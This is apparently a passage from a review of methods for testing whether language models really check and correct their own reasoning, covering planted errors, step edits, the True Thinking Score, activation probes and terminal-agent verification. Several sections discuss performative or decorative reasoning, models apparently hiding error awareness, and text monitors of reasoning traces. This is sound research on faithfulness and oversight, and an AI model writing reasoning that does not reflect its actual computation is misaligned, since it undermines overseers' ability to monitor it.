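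Yang and colleagues regard the improvement as evidence that the model learned to correct itself. But the questions have five options, so a model that switched at random from a wrong option to one of the other four would be right 25% of the time. Even after training, Huatuo-o1 did slightly worse than that. Random switching is a harsh comparison, because a model may be drawn to the same wrong options again, but the result gives little sign that the model could identify what to correct. The test also starts only from wrong answers, so it can't show whether training made the model more likely to abandon right ones.

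These results suggest that how often a model catches planted errors is a poor guide to how often it catches its own. Tsui accepts this and describes the 64.5% as a product of the experimental design rather than an estimate of failures in ordinary use.

Planting errors gives researchers more control than relying on errors that models or agents make on their own. With natural errors, someone first has to find the faulty step, and there is no version of the same text in which that step is right. Natural errors also cluster on hard problems, so a model may fail to correct them because the problem is difficult. When researchers plant an error, they know where it is and can compare two texts that differ in a single value. If a model objects to one much more often than to the other, the error must be responsible.

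Researchers can make the errors more realistic and still keep this control. They could sample many solutions from a model, pick a wrong value that appears in, say, one in ten of them, and insert it into one of the correct solutions. The error would then be one the model actually makes, its location would be known, and the model's own correct text would serve as the control.

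## Altering single steps to test their effect

Planted errors show whether a model reacts to wrong work, but not whether the checks it writes unprompted affect its answer. To test that, researchers change or remove part of a trace and see whether the answer changes.

### Truncation and added mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran two early tests of this kind on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. In the added-mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the other model changed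 24% to 20%, the chat model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

How much the reasoning affected the answer depended on the task. In the truncation test, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model solved 82% to 96% of the science questions without writing any reasoning, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

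If the final answer stays the same after a mistake is added to a reasoning step, the model may have ignored the altered step or corrected it, perhaps without saying so. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning trace that lists a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, and collected 21,238 continuations. Changing a number made the final answer wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school word problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic, so the final answer depended far more on the written steps when the task was difficult for the model.

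When Gemma's answer stayed right, a language model judged whether Gemma had silently bypassed the altered step or explicitly corrected it. The share of silent bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how Jia and Mu worded the judge's instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.4% of 500 cases, and they often labelled a case a silent bypass when the main judge had labelled it a correction. The experiment gives solid evidence on whether an error spreads, but its counts of self-correction depend heavily on the judge.

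### Sampling again from each sentence

A sentence can also matter by changing the text that follows it, an effect that may not show if the model is made to answer immediately. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence in a trace, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second group, they selected the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between these and the first group.

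One study analysed 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back to earlier work, had more influence than calculations. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer immediately, calculations had the most influence.

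In one problem that shows the difference, the model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 takes only three. The model's chance of success falls over several sentences, then rises sharply in sentence 13, when it starts to convert the number to decimal. Forcing an answer at that point does not reveal the rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion. The conversion gives 19, and the model notes the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic and finds the mistake about the leading digit, which looks like a genuine, well-targeted correction.

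Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure, the advantage of a step. It is the chance of reaching the trace's final answer after the step, minus the chance before it. They estimated each chance from 50 continuations. In one geometry solution, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the answer doesn't change. Later it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences are similar, and language models were poor at identifying influential steps from their text, especially in correct solutions.

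Resampling can make reliable correction look unimportant. Suppose a model has written 12 × 15 = 170 and would catch the error in 95% of its continuations. Its chance of success is already about 95% before the correction, so the correction can add only five points. If the model caught the error half the time, the same correction would add 50 points. Du and colleagues call a step consequential only if it changes the chance of success by more than 10 points, so they would count only the less reliable model's correction.

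Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not formally examine error correction or fully account for outcomes that several parts of a trace could each produce. In a follow-up, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often restate an idea after researchers remove it. They resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, then measured the effect of its complete absence. A similar procedure for checks would show how a model performs when it never checks its work.

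### The True Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) edit the text and force an answer, testing each step in two settings. They call steps that affect the model's prediction "true thinking" and the others decorative.

The calculation works like this:

1. The model's answer after its complete trace becomes the reference answer, y*.
2. For each step, researchers prepare an altered version by adding a random whole number between −3 and 3, but not 0, to each number in it. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.
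3. They also prepare an altered context, in which they change the numbers in all the steps before it.
4. They give the model each combination of context and step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that it assigns to y*.

Two differences follow from these four probabilities:

necessity = P(y* | intact context, intact step) − P(y* | intact context, altered step)

sufficiency = P(y* | altered context, intact step) − P(y* | altered context, altered step)

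The True Thinking Score (TTS) is half the sum of their absolute values:

TTS = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose the model works out the baker's sum correctly, 12 × 15 = 180 and 180 − 147 = 33, and then checks the subtraction by adding 147 + 33 = 180. The altered context might read 13 × 17 = 181 and 182 − 145 = 35, and the altered check might read 148 + 31 = 182. The probabilities below are invented.

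| Earlier steps | Check | Probability of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.96 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.40 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 |

Necessity is 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02, and sufficiency is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The score is their average, 0.16. The check makes a considerable difference when the earlier work is wrong but almost none when it is right.

### How many steps are decorative?

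The current version of the paper covers eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning its necessity and sufficiency add up to at most 0.01. They compared eight of the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. About 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps were decorative, and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's. Nemotron3-Super-120B had the highest average score, but nearly 30% of its steps were decorative too.

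Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with larger models relying less on their written reasoning on most tasks. The two studies used different measures, models and tasks, so we can't tell from either result how size affects the use of written steps.

Influence is also concentrated in a few steps. In a 7-billion-parameter model's traces on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, but 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. The other 93.6% of steps must therefore have averaged below about 0.01.

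Most decorative steps are intermediate calculations, but some are self-verification. In one example, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" and works out the same expression to more decimal places. Every step of this check scores below 0.005. Some checks therefore have almost no measured influence, but the breakdown of decorative steps by type doesn't show what proportion of all checks are like this.

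To test the score, Zhao and colleagues removed steps from the traces of Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from the remaining steps. Removing the lowest-scoring half preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces. After training, its reasoning on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as 66%.

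The score evidently identifies text that a model can do without, but that text may include sound checks that found nothing wrong.

### Checks that rightly pass

As with confirmatory reflections, low influence doesn't prove that a check was fake, because a sound check of a correct answer should leave it unchanged. This objection is serious because most checks in successful traces follow work that is already correct.

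This applies directly to the necessity effect. A competent model can detect that the altered check is faulty and that the earlier steps are right, so it should keep its answer even though 148 + 31 is not 182. Necessity will then be close to zero. Du and colleagues make a related point about resampling. If a model can work out a logical expression correctly from any point in its trace, a step that the argument requires may still add nothing to its chance of success.

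The altered context partly addresses this problem by testing whether the model would follow the check if the earlier work were wrong. In the baker example, a necessity of zero would still leave a score of 0.15, far above the threshold for a decorative step. A sound check that the model would follow when needed can therefore score well even if it changed nothing in the original trace. A check counts as decorative only if it has almost no effect in either context.

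However, sufficiency can be zero for opposite reasons, as these invented cases show:

| P(33), altered context and intact check | P(33), altered context and altered check | Sufficiency | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | The model solves the problem without the check |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | The model ignores a correct check |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | The model follows the check |

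Only the middle row suggests that the check is useless to the model. In the top row, the model still has the original question and can solve it again, and is more likely to do so when the problem is easy for it. The octagon check could belong to either of these rows. Publishing all four probabilities, instead of only the score, would help distinguish these cases.

The altered context may also leave the answer in place. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changes the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth in both contexts. But the earlier steps already state the answer, and because cot x contains no number to change, the model can still read it there in the altered context. The example is therefore weak evidence of whether the model would use the check if the earlier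 work had gone wrong.

A high sufficiency score does not prove that the model checked its answer either. The intact check in the baker example contains the number 33, and the model may just repeat the last plausible answer it has seen. An empty restatement, "So the answer is 33", could have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps tend to score higher, possibly because they more often contain the answer.

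More fundamentally, the researchers supply the same check whether the earlier work is right or wrong. The score can show that a correct check influences the answer, but testing whether the model would write a correct check after making an error requires error injection. A model that follows every check it reads but writes "yes, that is correct" after every mistake could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

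### Making a model use an ignored check

Zhao and colleagues also examined cases where the earlier steps were wrong, a later check was right, and the model still gave the wrong answer. Every step in these checks scored below 0.005. These cases resemble the middle row of the table above, and the objection about checks that rightly pass does not apply because there was an error to correct.

The researchers then tried to make the model use the check by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for steps with scores of zero from the average for steps with scores of at least 0.9. When they added this difference at one layer while the model processed the ignored check, the model reached the right answer in about 51% of cases at best. Without steering, the figure was zero by construction.

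The result suggests that whether a model uses a written check depends partly on an internal state that researchers can change. In related tests, steering also raised the model's attention to the chosen step by an average of 193%. So a model can fail to use a check even when the text contains the necessary information.

But 51% is the result at the most successful layer, and the experiment needs a comparison with random changes of the same size. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison in other tests. When they steered models to follow a faulty step, 14% to 60% of right answers became wrong, compared with 2% to 22% under random changes. When they steered models to disregard a faulty step, 35% to 91% of wrong answers became right, compared with 21% to 77% under random changes. They do not describe a random comparison for the ignored checks, so some of those recoveries may have come from disturbing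 the model, whatever the direction of the change.

### Other limits of the score

An important step can look decorative when another step does the same job. If a model checks an answer of 33 by adding and again by counting in tens, changing either check may have no effect because the other still supports the answer. The altered context is meant to weaken that earlier support, and the pruning test gives some reassurance because it removes many low-scoring steps at once. But the method scores a check sentence by sentence. When it tests the last sentence of a long check, the earlier sentences count as context, so researchers alter them too, and the model is left with a conclusion without the argument that led to it.

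Like some planted errors, the edits are also unnatural, and a model may ignore text such as 13 × 17 = 181 because it looks garbled. Macar and colleagues found a similar problem when they inserted sentences into traces in which models were deciding whether to blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had small and unstable effects on the decision. The effects were much larger when the inserted sentence had the intended meaning and the model itself had produced it at that point. The size of the difference may differ in mathematics, since these traces involved decisions rather than calculations, but the comparison shows that a weak response to an edit does not necessarily mean the original step was unimportant.

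There is no natural boundary at 0.005. Zhao and colleagues treat the score as continuous, and their steering tests would support a higher cut-off, because directions built from steps scoring below 0.03 had negligible effects. A higher cut-off would raise every reported share of decorative steps. A low score can also correspond to a large relative change when the model's confidence is near 1. If altering a check lowers confidence from 99.9% to 99.5%, necessity is only 0.004, but the chance of a different answer rises fivefold. Whether that increase matters depends on what the model is used for, so a comparison between models should report the share of decorative steps at several cut-offs.

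The reference answer is the model's own, whether or not it is correct. This suits a measure of influence and lets researchers score traces without an answer key. But taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. A check that leads the model to replace the correct answer, 33, with 23 can score as highly as one that leads it to make the opposite change. Du and colleagues define their measure for both the model's final answer and the correct one, and keep the sign. For self-correction, the useful quantity is the change in the probability of the correct answer, reported separately for traces where the earlier work was right and where it was wrong.

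## Reading the model's internal states

Editing a trace shows whether the text affects the answer, but not what happens inside a model that corrects an error without comment or writes a check without checking anything. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later computation depends on them. If the activations indicate that a step is wrong, the model may have registered an error that it didn't mention in the text. If the final answer can already be predicted from the activations while the model is still writing about its options, the weighing may be feigned.

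### What a probe can show

Researchers usually read activations with a probe. To build one that recognises wrong answers, they take these steps:

1. They collect many traces and record the activations at a fixed point, such as the last token of each candidate answer.
2. They use an answer key to label each candidate as right or wrong.
3. They fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest kind calculates σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability.
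4. They test the classifier on new problems.

The probe reads the model's internal states without changing the model. Probes are often scored by AUC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right, and likewise at other levels.

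A high AUC shows that information about errors can be decoded from the model's internal states, but other evidence is needed to show that the model uses this information or that a written check expresses it.

| Claim | In the baker's sum | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The activations after "170" reveal that the product is wrong | A probe that works on new problems |
| Used | This information changes what the model does next | Altering the activations, or a choice that depends on the information |
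| Expressed | "Let me check the product" appears because of this information | Altering the activations to see whether the written check changes |

### Probes for correctness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes for six open reasoning models, using three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They split each reasoning trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning. Another language model extracted the candidate answer from each piece and compared it with the reference answer. The probe predicted whether the candidate was right from the reasoning model's activations at the end of the piece.

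For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For a larger model, the AUC exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but on only 25 problems. Zhang and colleagues describe the average calibration error as below 0.1, which holds for 18 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set. The highest error was 0.14.

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles, so it evidently had not picked up a general signal of error.

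Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first candidate answer whose score reached a set threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.85 cut the number of tokens by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 cut tokens by 19% and left accuracy unchanged. Stopping after a fixed number of candidates gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same length.

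They conclude that the models encode information about whether their answers are correct but "fail to exploit it". That a model keeps writing is weak evidence of this failure, because training that rewards right answers but not short traces does little to make a model stop when it is probably right. A more direct test could check whether the model changes its answer more often after candidates that the probe rates as unlikely to be correct, which the early-stopping experiment doesn't measure.

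A correctness probe may also be measuring how hard the problem is. Before the model had written a candidate answer, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict whether it would be right. The prediction can't come from detecting an error in the answer, because the answer doesn't exist yet. It may only reflect that the model usually fails on problems of this kind.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether their probe detected more than problem difficulty. The probe distinguished right from wrong complete solutions by Qwen2.5-3B with an AUC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. For four other models, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.85. To control for difficulty, they sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. On the 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B produced both, the probe's average error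 score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for right ones, so it was detecting more than difficulty.

The control results were less favourable for other models. The scores for Qwen2.5-14B differed only slightly, at 0.50 and 0.45. For the one reasoning model, a distilled version of R1, correct traces scored higher than incorrect ones, but this result was based on 14 problems and was not statistically significant. The evidence that these probes detect errors is therefore weakest for reasoning models, which write the most checks.

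Yuan and colleagues argue that the models conceal what they know. After only the first step of a solution, a probe predicted failure with an AUC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the text of that step reached 0.59. But the classifier used only which words appeared, and a capable language model that could follow the reasoning might have predicted failure better from the same text. The probe also worked before any error had appeared, when the model could have been concealing at most a poor chance of success.

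### Probes for the final answer

A different kind of probe predicts which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the model has written 23 as the answer to the baker's sum and is about to submit it. A good final-answer probe will predict 23 with high confidence, even though a good correctness probe will give 23 a low score. So a confident prediction from the final-answer probe doesn't show that the work is free of errors or that the model has checked it. If the final-answer probe predicts 33 while the text still has 23, the model will probably correct its answer, but it may do so by finding its mistake or just by solving the sum again.

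Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used final-answer probes to look for performative reasoning in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues predicted the final answer in three ways:

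- **Probe:** a classifier reads the activations for all the text so far and gives a probability for each option. It learns which tokens to weight most heavily.
- **Forced answering:** the researchers record the probability that the model gives each letter.
- **Text monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial trace and names the answer the text is heading towards, or replies "N/A".

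For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best probe predicted the final answer correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over positions in the trace. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, close to guessing, which suggests that the probe wasn't working out the answers itself. A simpler probe that read one token at a time reached 31.9%, so the information seems to be located at particular tokens.

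On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In one trace, R1 writes that it needs to recall what "New World Order" meant and goes through the four options three times. The probe assigned over 90% confidence to the eventual answer throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods improved more gradually.

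Boppana and colleagues express the contrast as a performativity rate, which compares how fast the accuracy of two methods rises over a trace:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

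Suppose, as an invented example, that over a whole trace the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 20% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.6. If both rise from 30% to 100%, the rate is 0. It is also 0 if the probe stays at 95% and the monitor at 10%, even though the answer is then not apparent from the text at any point. The rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside the accuracy curves. The contrast between harder and easier questions is also weaker for GPT-OSS than for R1, with GPT-OSS's rate on the harder questions about half its rate on the easier ones.

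The monitor had instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. This probably widened the gap, because the monitor measured when the text commits to an answer. A model may favour one option and still have good reason to examine the others. Its reasoning is performative only if the answer is already fixed, and a confident prediction of the answer doesn't prove that the remaining text wouldn't have changed it.

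Early stopping is a partial test. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text was evidently unnecessary for the answers. The 3% loss in accuracy may be partly due to late corrections that were cut off, as well as mistakes by the probe.

Forced answering also has weaknesses as a measure of what a model believes. It interrupts the model and makes it compute an answer it might not yet have had. In distilled R1 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse predictors in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were working on when the trace was cut.

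### Written doubt and internal confidence

If a model writes "wait" even when its answer is settled, its expressions of doubt are probably habit. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label "inflection points" in R1's traces, steps where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders earlier reasoning. They called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of 522 traces qualified.

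Highly confident traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Doubt in the text is therefore more common when internal confidence is lower. But *Reasoning Theater* states in its abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts, which is a much stronger claim than a twofold difference supports.

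R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflection points per step, which implies that highly confident traces contained about 28% of all steps and 15% of the inflection points. The remaining 85% weren't necessarily in traces where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. A trace in which the prediction stayed at 70% throughout would also count as less confident.

In a separate analysis, Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a 20% change in the probe's confidence in its top answer between two steps, and counted inflection points within ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift as in windows without one. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and R1's inflection points did little to predict a later shift on either set. Results for GPT-OSS were mixed, and other window sizes and thresholds changed the pattern substantially. They report no consistent relationship in time between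 shifts and inflection points.

Single traces can be more convincing. In a question about Python 3, the probe predicted an answer that would be right for Python 2, with about 90% confidence. At step 38, R1 wrote that the versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. The written correction matches a real change in the predicted answer, though that alone doesn't show which caused the other.

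*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* found lower accuracy in traces where the model changed strategy. This is consistent with the conclusion that written doubt is often genuine, because a model can express real uncertainty and then fail to resolve it.

### Altering the parts that check

Researchers can test whether a model uses information to check its work by altering the parts of the model that seem to carry that information. Many studies alter attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that altering a head gives stronger evidence than observing which tokens it attends to.

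In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. They followed the R1-Zero training recipe, and the model learned to mark every attempt as "this works" or "not 28".

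A probe could detect from the activations just before this verdict whether the attempt had succeeded, usually with over 90% accuracy. Lee and colleagues then found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attended to the target number in the question. Switching off all 33, or a selected three, made the model reject correct solutions and keep searching in nearly all of 300 cases.

This supports all three claims for this small task: the result of the comparison is decodable, the model uses it to decide whether to stop, and the written verdict depends on it. But the main test used only correct solutions, so it shows that the heads help the model recognise a match. It is less clear whether they also help it reject wrong solutions, because a model that has no access to the target might answer "not 28" by default.

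Most problems don't state the answer in advance, and larger models may check in several ways. When Lee and colleagues switched off 351 of the 1,920 heads in a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, the model usually rejected the correct solution at first, then corrected itself, writing, for example, "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The rest of the model could evidently still make the comparison.

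Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, examined why models overlook simple arithmetic errors. They gave four small models short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and asked whether each was valid. Each faulty solution was paired with a sound one, and a model had to judge both correctly to get the pair right. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 60% of pairs right, but only 12.4% when the same wrong number appeared in the final answer as well, so that Jane had 16 apples. All four models could add the numbers correctly when asked.

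The models seem to have compared the two written numbers without checking the sum. Bertolazzi and colleagues found "consistency heads" whose attention was high when the digits matched. They then used activation patching, copying the activations of six consistency heads from a run on a solution whose numbers disagreed into a run on one where both numbers were wrong but matched. The models then detected the error much more often. The patch made them respond as if the numbers disagreed, so it shows that these heads influence the verdict, but not that they can detect a wrong sum.

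The order of computation may explain the weakness. The comparison happens in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only from higher layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the activations from layer 22 and added them to layer 1 at the next digit, so that the later computation could use the sum from the start. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Because the score covers both solutions in each pair, the model can't have achieved this gain by calling every solution invalid.

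This result suggests one way a written check could help. When a model writes out "5 + 8 = 13", the result from its higher layers becomes text, and its lower layers can compare that text with the earlier 16. A model that must give a one-word verdict can't do this. The experiment tested only single-digit addition in small models, so it can't show that reasoning models work this way.

Yuan and colleagues altered the signals that their error probe found, and concluded that these signals were "diagnostic, not causal". Subtracting the error direction, the pattern of activations that the probe associates with errors, raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. A stronger subtraction lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 6 points. Mixing that model's activations equally with those from a correct trace reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero.

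These experiments don't establish that the model ignores the signal. An intervention that stops a model from producing any right answers has probably damaged it, so the result reveals little about what the original activations were for. Accuracy is also an odd outcome to measure in the subtraction test. If a model uses an error signal to decide when to check, removing the signal should make it check less, without removing the errors themselves. To test this, the researchers would need to count the model's written objections and repairs.

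Successful interventions can also mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites earlier work in which patching changed a model's output through a normally dormant pathway. Adding layer 22 to layer 1 deliberately creates a connection the model lacks, so it shows what the model could do with the information, but not what it normally does.

A better experiment on self-correction would start with pairs of texts that differ only in a planted error. Researchers could train a probe to tell the two texts apart, and because both involve the same problem, its difficulty couldn't explain the probe's success. They could then strengthen or weaken the signal the probe detects and count how often the model objects and how often it repairs the error.

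### Acting on confidence

Behaviour can also show that a model uses information about its own reliability, so researchers don't need to use a probe or trust what the model writes about itself. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted tests that psychologists use to study metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own internal states, in animals. An animal can't describe its confidence in words, but it may show metacognition by declining difficult trials.

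In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model answers a question or passes it to a simulated teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. A model with access to its own confidence should pass along the questions it would get wrong. It could also do this by recognising question types that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and rated difficulty.

After these controls, many models still delegated more of the questions they had failed in an earlier test, but the relationship was weak, with a highest partial correlation of 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets. Ackerman also measured uncertainty by how widely a model spread probability over the answer options in the earlier test. For the best model, this measure's correlation with delegation was nearly 0.5. The models often relied at least as much on superficial features, and nearly 30% of the features that predicted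 delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than either could have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. Because a new prompt can change an answer by itself, in a control condition he told the model that its response had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often than in the control condition, but at best about half as much as perfect anticipation would require. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, none of the alternative strategies Ackerman tested could explain the results on both question sets.

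These games provide evidence that some models use information about their own confidence or likely answers. They don't test whether a model finds errors in its work, because in the Delegate Game the model decides before it has written a solution, and in the Second Chance Game it is told that it was wrong. A version closer to self-correction would let the model write a solution, then choose whether to submit it or hand the problem over, with the same controls for difficulty.

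## Comparing the system's own verdict with the truth

Researchers can also test self-verification without looking inside the model. They record what the system concludes about its own finished work, check independently whether the work was right, and record what the system does next. This measures how often the system flags correct work as wrong and how often it catches errors it made itself, which tests with planted errors can't measure.

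### Ten agents at the command line

Terminal agents are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1. One task is to complete an unfinished proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In one session, the model GLM-5.2 writes a full proof and runs the Coq compiler, which rejects it. The model works out that it used an assumption in the wrong direction, rewrites that part, compiles the proof again and finishes.

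The official evaluator looks only at the final state, so it would score this session as a success and miss the correction. Luo and colleagues recovered the earlier state in five steps:

1. Three language models read the record of the session and marked the command after which the agent first had a complete solution that it could have submitted.
2. The same three models classified the agent's first round of checks on that solution. The checks either exposed an error, found none, or gave no usable result.
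3. A program repeated the agent's commands in a fresh environment and stopped at the marked command.
4. The official evaluator tested the solution as it stood at that point.
5. The researchers compared this result with the agent's own checks and with the final score.

Replaying the commands gave a valid result in 98% of the sessions where it was tried. In the Coq session, the first solution was wrong, the check exposed the error, and the final solution was right.

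On average, the agents checked 99.53% of their first complete solutions. The checks exposed an error in 61.43% of the wrong solutions and found none in 90.25% of the right ones, so they clearly passed the discrimination test. The agents then repaired 49.36% of the exposed errors.

On average, 31.93% of the first solutions were right. For 1,000 solutions, these averages give the following counts, if every check produces a usable result (99.36% did):

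| First solution | Check exposes an error | Check finds no error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (681) | 418 detected errors | 263 missed errors |
| Right (319) | 31 false alarms | 288 correct passes |

### Why a pass means so little

When a check exposed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. When it found none, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time. Bayes' rule explains the difference. If p is the share of first solutions that are right, then

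P(right | pass) = p × P(pass | right) / [p × P(pass | right) + (1 − p) × P(pass | wrong)].

With the averages above, this is

0.3193 × 0.9025 / (0.3193 × 0.9025 + 0.6807 × 0.3857) ≈ 0.52.

The result differs slightly from the reported 51.52% because Luo and colleagues calculated the rate for each agent and averaged the rates. A pass raises the chance that a solution is right from 32% to 52%. That is useful information, but it doesn't justify stopping work, since nearly half of the solutions that pass are still wrong.

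Both figures depend heavily on how often the first solution is right. If 80% of first solutions had been right and the checks had worked equally well, about 90% of passes but only about 61% of error signals would have been reliable. So neither the 51.52% nor the 92.65% measures the quality of the checks alone.

The individual agents show this well:

| Agent | First solutions right | Errors detected | Passes that were reliable | Detected errors repaired | Final accuracy |
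|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B detected a much larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5, but its passes were less than half as reliable because it started with far fewer right solutions. Across all ten agents, the share of errors detected correlates with final accuracy at about −0.92. As with Li's accuracy-correction paradox, stronger agents probably had subtler errors left to find, so the correlation doesn't mean that they are worse at checking.

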